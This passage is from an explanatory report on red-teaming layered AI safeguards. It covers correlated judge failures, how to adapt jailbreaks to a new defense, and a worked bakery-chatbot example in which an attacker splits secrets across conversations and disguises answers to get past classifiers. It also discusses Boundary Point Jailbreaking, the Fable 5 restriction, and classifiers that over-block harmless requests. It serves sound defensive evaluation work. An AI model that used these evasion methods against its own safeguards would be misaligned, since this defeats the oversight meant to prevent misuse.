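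*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 AI agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. Both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one judge with a list of fixed text rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent of actions got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independence.

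Improving one layer does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer actions, but it caught no more of the actions that had gotten past any group of three judges. A layer can also be weak even if its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. The rules missed 52.9 percent of a separate set of actions that they were not written for.

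Safeguards can also fail on the same requests because some requests are easier to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately on 100 harmful requests. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding the strongest one, a separate guard model. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request reduced the average correlation between safeguards to 0.171. Correlated failures alone therefore do not prove that two safeguards share a flaw.

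They also attacked the safeguards in combination. In every comparison precise enough to be useful, the attack succeeded more often than predicted from the separate results. In one test, the combination also refused 83 percent of harmless requests, not the predicted 60 percent.

Yang's measurements, by contrast, used a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the layers. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every layer misses, and can raise all the layers' miss rates at once. So two layers with a low correlation on ordinary attacks may give little protection against someone who has time to search.

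### What a failed transfer means

An adapted attack can fail because the safeguard is stronger or because the adaptation was poor. Poor adaptation explains GCG's original failure against RMU. It also explains why PAP failed against the system that STACK later broke. PAP worked well enough against the model's own refusals but had no way to get past the system's classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues then used PAP in STACK to handle the refusals and added other text to get past the classifiers.

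Several observations can help tell the two cases apart. If the attack reaches its goal and the reply is still useless, the goal is probably wrong. If the attack cannot reach its goal but gets closer with more computation, the search probably stopped too early. If prompts fail but tampering recovers the ability, the model still has the ability. A better prompt attack may then exist, but not necessarily, because tampering can put a model into states that no prompt produces.

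Switching to a different kind of attack can reveal more than running the same search longer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let only 3 percent of attacks succeed when a genetic search recombined stock sentences. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19 percent succeeded, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. Running the genetic search longer might never have revealed this weakness.

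A failed attack is stronger evidence for a safeguard when the safeguard's design predicts the failure and a check shows that the test could have detected success. The data filtering experiments come closest to meeting both conditions. As the design predicts, harmless training did not restore the missing knowledge. The models also answered well when a prompt supplied that knowledge, which shows that the test could have detected success. Their failures without such a prompt are therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge than a broken model.

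NPO's partial resistance is harder to interpret because it may reflect removed knowledge, lost general ability or a prompt search better suited to RMU. To help separate these explanations, researchers could design a search for NPO and compare the results with those from a model that has lost as much general ability but has not undergone unlearning.

FAR.AI found no jailbreaks on some models, but nobody had adapted the attacks to those models. The results are good evidence that these models resist known techniques in new combinations. To learn whether the safeguards themselves are stronger, an evaluator would have to study how each safeguard blocks an attack and design the next attack around that.

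## How to build an attack suite that keeps up with new defenses

An attack suite is a maintained collection of attack methods, with rules for adapting and running them. It lasts longer if it records the methods behind its prompts and the assumption each method breaks. Finished prompts go out of date as soon as developers patch them, but a new safeguard often relies on an assumption that an attack has already broken elsewhere.

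### From a claim to a list of attacks

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must achieve, listing the safeguards they plan to use, gathering evidence that these work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. An attack suite mainly supplies evidence, but an evaluator can't choose the attacks until the developer has stated a requirement. Usage policies typically ban actions such as cyberattacks. UK AISI recommends turning such a ban into a requirement that the safeguards prevent the action, and naming the attackers and assumptions the developer has in mind.

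Official guidance has grown since then. UK AISI reported that an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. In October, UK AISI published its view of the technical practices AI developers most urgently need.

Suppose a bakery's chatbot knows 100 secret recipes. The chatbot is trained to refuse requests for them, and a classifier ends any conversation in which a recipe appears. The bakery claims that a customer with only the chat window can't get a usable recipe within 1,000 queries. This claim specifies the attacker's access and query limit, so an attack that needs access to the model's weights would not refute it.

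The claim depends on at least three assumptions: the model recognizes a request for a recipe in any wording, the classifier recognizes a recipe in any form, and the whole recipe appears in one conversation. The evaluator can attack the first with a search that rewords the request, the second by having the model disguise its answer, and the third by splitting the recipe across several conversations.

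Earlier cases supply methods for other assumptions.

| What the safeguard assumes | Method to adapt | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| If a gradient search fails, no attack exists | Find a substitute for the step that blocks the gradient | Thermometer encoding |
| A model that won't begin a harmful reply won't write one | Supply the opening, or search for a prompt that produces it | Refusal training |
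| Knowledge that the model doesn't show is gone | Remove directions from its activity, or fine-tune it briefly on harmless text | RMU |
| Harmful text always produces similar internal activity | Build up context over a long conversation | Circuit breakers |
| The attacker doesn't care whether the model stays useful | Train for harm and general ability together | Vaccine, CTRAP |
| The attacker doesn't know about a hidden check | Give the attacking model the design | MELON |
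| The attacker must beat every layer at once | Develop an attack on each layer, then combine them | The system that STACK broke |

### Running the attacks

The evaluator first runs each attack on the bakery's model without its safeguards. If the disguised answers are nonsense there, their failure against the classifier would not show that the classifier stopped them. This check can still mislead, as when GCG passed it by overcoming a model's refusals but then failed against RMU, which produces noise instead of refusals. A second check, on a weakened copy of the real safeguard (such as the classifier with a more lenient threshold), would show whether the attack can beat that kind of defense at all.

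She then adapts the attack. If the classifier still recognizes a list of quantities, she might ask how much more flour than sugar a cake needs, because a ratio looks less like a recipe. She should tune the attack on a few practice recipes and measure its success on the others, so she doesn't mistake a trick that works for only one recipe for a general method.

She should also fix a budget in advance, covering queries, computing costs, accounts and hours of human work. Otherwise she could stop whenever the result suited her, or spend far longer on one of the safeguards she is comparing than on another. The budget can include a stopping rule. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop, for example, keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

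Some attacks should stay hidden from the developer until the test is over, so that the defense can't be tuned to them. The evaluator should also record every failed attack, with the results of the checks, the versions tried and the reason for stopping. Without this record, the next evaluator can't tell whether an attack failed because it had the wrong goal or because the budget ran out.

### Why the average misleads

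Suppose that with 1,000 queries per recipe, rewording obtains 2 of the 100 recipes, disguised answers obtain 5, and splitting obtains 60. The average success rate is

$$\frac{2+5+60}{3}\approx 22\%$$

This figure does not describe what a sensible attacker would achieve. An attacker who chooses splitting gets 60 recipes, enough to refute the bakery's claim. One who can try all three gets between 60 and 67, depending on how many recipes the attacks have in common.

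The average also depends on how many weak attacks the evaluator includes. Adding five attacks that never work would lower it to about 8 percent without making any recipe harder to obtain. This made TAR look stronger in its original evaluation. The evaluator should therefore report each attack's success rate separately, along with the share of recipes that at least one attack obtained.

A test on 100 recipes is too small to rank the two weaker attacks. Their 95 percent intervals overlap, running from about 0.6 to 7 percent for rewording and from 2 to 11 percent for disguised answers. Splitting is clearly the strongest of the three, with an interval of 50 to 69 percent.

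### Success as a function of budget

Even the 60 percent applies only to one budget. The next table shows how many recipes each attack might have obtained along the way.

| Attack | 10 queries per recipe | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disguised answers | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Splitting across conversations | 0 | 15 | 60 |

With ten queries, rewording looks like the strongest attack, and splitting fails because most recipes have too many ingredients and steps to cover in ten questions. Rewording then stops improving, so strengthening it probably requires a new idea rather than more queries. The other two attacks are still improving at 1,000 queries, and more queries would probably obtain more recipes. The table also shows that if the bakery limited each customer to 100 queries per recipe, splitting would obtain 15 recipes instead of 60, unless the attacker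 could open more accounts.

An evaluator can't reliably calculate such a curve from the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$S(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker with one attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had that same independent chance of success, the rate would be 38 percent within ten attempts and 99 percent within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63.0 percent. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others, so the attacker succeeds early on the easy ones and rarely succeeds on the rest.

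A curve in dollars should separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it. If finding it costs $F$ and each later request costs $c$, then $k$ requests cost

$$C(k)=F+kc$$

For Boundary Point Jailbreaking, $F$ includes $330 in queries for the search on Claude and months of research to develop the method. Someone who receives the finished text pays only $c$ per request, so the evaluator should state which attacker the curve describes.

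Evaluators also need separate curves for different kinds of harm. Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He calls time a rough metric, and it partly reflects his team's skill.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) explains how a developer could base a deployment decision on such measurements. The developer puts the effort an attacker needs, the results of dangerous capability tests and an analysis of likely attackers into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the safeguards would reduce real misuse. The developer can then set a limit on acceptable risk and keep updating the estimate after release, for instance with results from a jailbreak bounty program. The paper's worked example tests the safeguards separately and combines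 the results, because testing them all together is often impractical. This is risky because different safeguards often miss the same attacks, and an attacker may be able to defeat them one at a time.

### Errors by automated judges

A person could read every reply in the bakery test, but large evaluations rely on language models as judges. The judges that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If $s$ is the true success rate, these errors produce

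$$\text{measured rate}=s\,(1-0.236)+(1-s)\times 0.023$$

A true rate of 60 percent would be measured as 47 percent, and a true rate of 2 percent as nearly 4 percent. At the lower rate, about six in ten of the counted successes would be false. The judges would make a weak safeguard look better than it is and a strong one look worse.

People should recheck every apparent success against a strong safeguard, since there are few, and a sample of the apparent failures against a weak one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success independently judged again. Rechecking only the successes removes false ones but can't find attacks that worked and were judged to have failed.

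An evaluator can also solve the equation for $s$ to correct a measured rate, if the error rates apply to that test. Timm and colleagues' judges wrongly counted 7.6 percent of failed attempts on chemical weapons as successes, but less than 3 percent in every other area. The error rates also change when a search optimizes its attacks for a high score, since it may find attacks that fool the judge, so a different judge should do the final grading.

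### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A model can comply fully with a request and still give a wrong answer. Earlier studies found that complicated jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Some developers might hope this effect protects them, since attackers who need complicated jailbreaks would get poor answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the effect still holds for newer models.

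They worked at Anthropic and applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions, mostly in biology, so that they could compare each model's answers with and without the jailbreak. The loss is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the jailbreak}-\text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without the jailbreak}}$$

For each jailbreak and set of questions, ten ways of asking were tested and only the best was counted, to match what a motivated attacker would do. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7 percent. A large part of the difference came from jailbreaks that put the question into a cipher, because the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

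The loss also depended on the task. Across all models, it averaged 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0 percent on the WMDP biology questions, which mainly require recall. Zhu and colleagues consider this pattern only suggestive because it rests on five sets of questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent of its performance on average under some of the jailbreaks. The loss may therefore still matter for complex projects.

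Opus 4.6 lost only 2 percent of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. On the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, the attack got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed exchange classifier. During the search, text that was better at fooling the classifier did not make the model's answers worse.

Zhu and colleagues measured the 2 percent loss on questions that the model had no reason to refuse. It shows how much the added text disturbs the model's thinking, but it doesn't imply that an attacker would get nearly perfect answers to harmful questions. When Davies and colleagues used the attack on harmful questions, the average answer contained only about a quarter of the expected details before follow-up prompting. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks can't beat current classifiers.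 Still, their main recommendation is sound: a developer should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable without testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

The bakery's evaluator would have to bake the 60 recipes that splitting obtained. Suppose 45 of them produce the right cake, and 40 of those turn out to be in an ordinary cookbook. The bakery has lost five secrets, but its safeguard has failed 45 times, because the bakery claimed that nobody could get a usable recipe. An evaluator should report both the 45 failures, as a measure of how well the safeguard works, and the five lost secrets, as a measure of the harm done.

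### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over these two questions took one of the most capable AI models offline in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

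The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, notes in its newsletter that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak unblocked only requests of this kind.

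Weaker models could also find these vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the particular outputs in the report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the same prompts might still draw out vulnerabilities that are harder to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

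Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The programmer Simon Willison quotes someone who predicted this problem, arguing that the prompts were requests for defensive work and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

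If the Amazon report had included a measure of added harm, the government and Anthropic would at least have had a common basis for discussion. Even what counted as a jailbreak was in dispute that month. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### A proposed severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step up should be several times as serious as the one before. It combines scores for four properties:

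- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is available soon, but can't lower it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero for capability gain. A public scale would let others dispute that score.

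Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but it would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An evaluator should date each score and name the tools used for comparison.

The severity baseline includes other AI models, so if one company's powerful model has weak safeguards, a break in a competitor's model adds less harm and scores lower. This measures the added harm fairly, but it could weaken every company's incentive to fix the problem. Discoverability has a similar effect, because a jailbreak scores low while it is confidential and higher if it leaks. Evaluators should rescore a finding when the baseline or the jailbreak's discoverability changes, and should keep the severity score separate from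 whether the safeguard met its claim.

### Retiring and re-adapting attacks

Test results also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also recommend periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

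A new version of the safeguard is a reason to re-adapt the attacks in a suite. A better attacking model is another, even if the safeguard hasn't changed, as Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

The evaluator should retire an attack from the main test when it fails on every current target even after a serious attempt to adapt it. The attack should stay in a lightweight set that the evaluator runs on every release, because an update can reopen an old weakness. If two attacks obtain the same recipes by the same method, the evaluator can drop the one that takes more resources to run.

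Developers will train their safeguards on any attack they know about, which is useful if it fixes the underlying weakness and not if it only blocks the tested attacks. To check, the evaluator can divide her attacks into a disclosed set and a hidden set that use the same methods, then compare their success rates after the developer's fix. Suppose the bakery trains its classifier on her splitting attack, and the attack's success rate falls from 60 to 3 percent. If a hidden version that divides recipes differently still succeeds 40 percent of the time, the classifier has learned to recognize her disclosed questions but not the method. She has to replace each hidden attack once she discloses it, so the suite needs a steady supply of new ones.

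### Access for evaluators

An evaluator often needs more access than the attacker she represents. To check her attacks, she needs access to the model without its safeguards and to each safeguard on its own. It also helps her to know which layer blocked a query, because she has only weeks to find a weakness that outside attackers could spend years looking for. Her report should state what access she had, since a customer might not be able to carry out an attack that relied on it.

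Testing account bans requires similar care, because evaluators often work on accounts that are exempt from them, as UK AISI did for Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An evaluator could rerun the finished attack and part of the search on ordinary accounts to see how soon the company notices.

Some developers already provide deep access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarizes how Anthropic and OpenAI opened their systems to UK AISI and CAISI in 2025. But Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, and that when evaluators get special access, developers can strongly influence what those evaluators test and publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and to protect those criteria against gaming.

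### Disclosing what the suite finds

UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about Boundary Point Jailbreaking before publishing it. Many researchers have no such contacts. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

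Transferable attacks make the problem worse because one finding may affect several companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other affected companies.

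Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the matter. A coordination center called CERT/CC has handled similar reports for ordinary software since 1988.

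Google has objected that disclosure programs are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The time a fix takes probably varies by attack. A developer can block a particular prompt quickly, but a general search method may still work when the disclosure delay ends. In that case the finder can publish the success rate and the assumption that failed while withholding the attack text and code, as UK AISI did.

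### Fixed and adaptive tests

Fixed tests run the same attacks on every model, so anyone can repeat them and compare models or follow one model over time. They also cost little enough to run on every release. FAR.AI's leaderboard and AutoAttack are both fixed tests. But a safeguard may pass a fixed test only because nobody adapted the attacks to it.

An adaptive test more closely resembles what a determined attacker would do, but its result depends on the testers as well as the safeguard. If one team breaks a model in five hours and another team needs ten hours for a different model, the second model may be stronger or the second team may be slower.

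Evaluators can make adaptive tests more comparable by standardizing the effort instead of the prompts. They would test every safeguard with the same attacking model, the same judge, the same number of queries, and the same number of hours for a person to study the design. Several independent runs would show how much the results vary by chance. The comparison would still be somewhat unfair, because a given attacker may be better suited to attacking one safeguard than another.

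The evaluator should run the fixed test first because it takes little effort, and if a safeguard fails under the conditions its claim covers, that failure is enough to refute the claim. She can then reserve adaptive attacks for the safeguards that passed. When an adapted attack succeeds, she can add a general version of it to the next fixed test.
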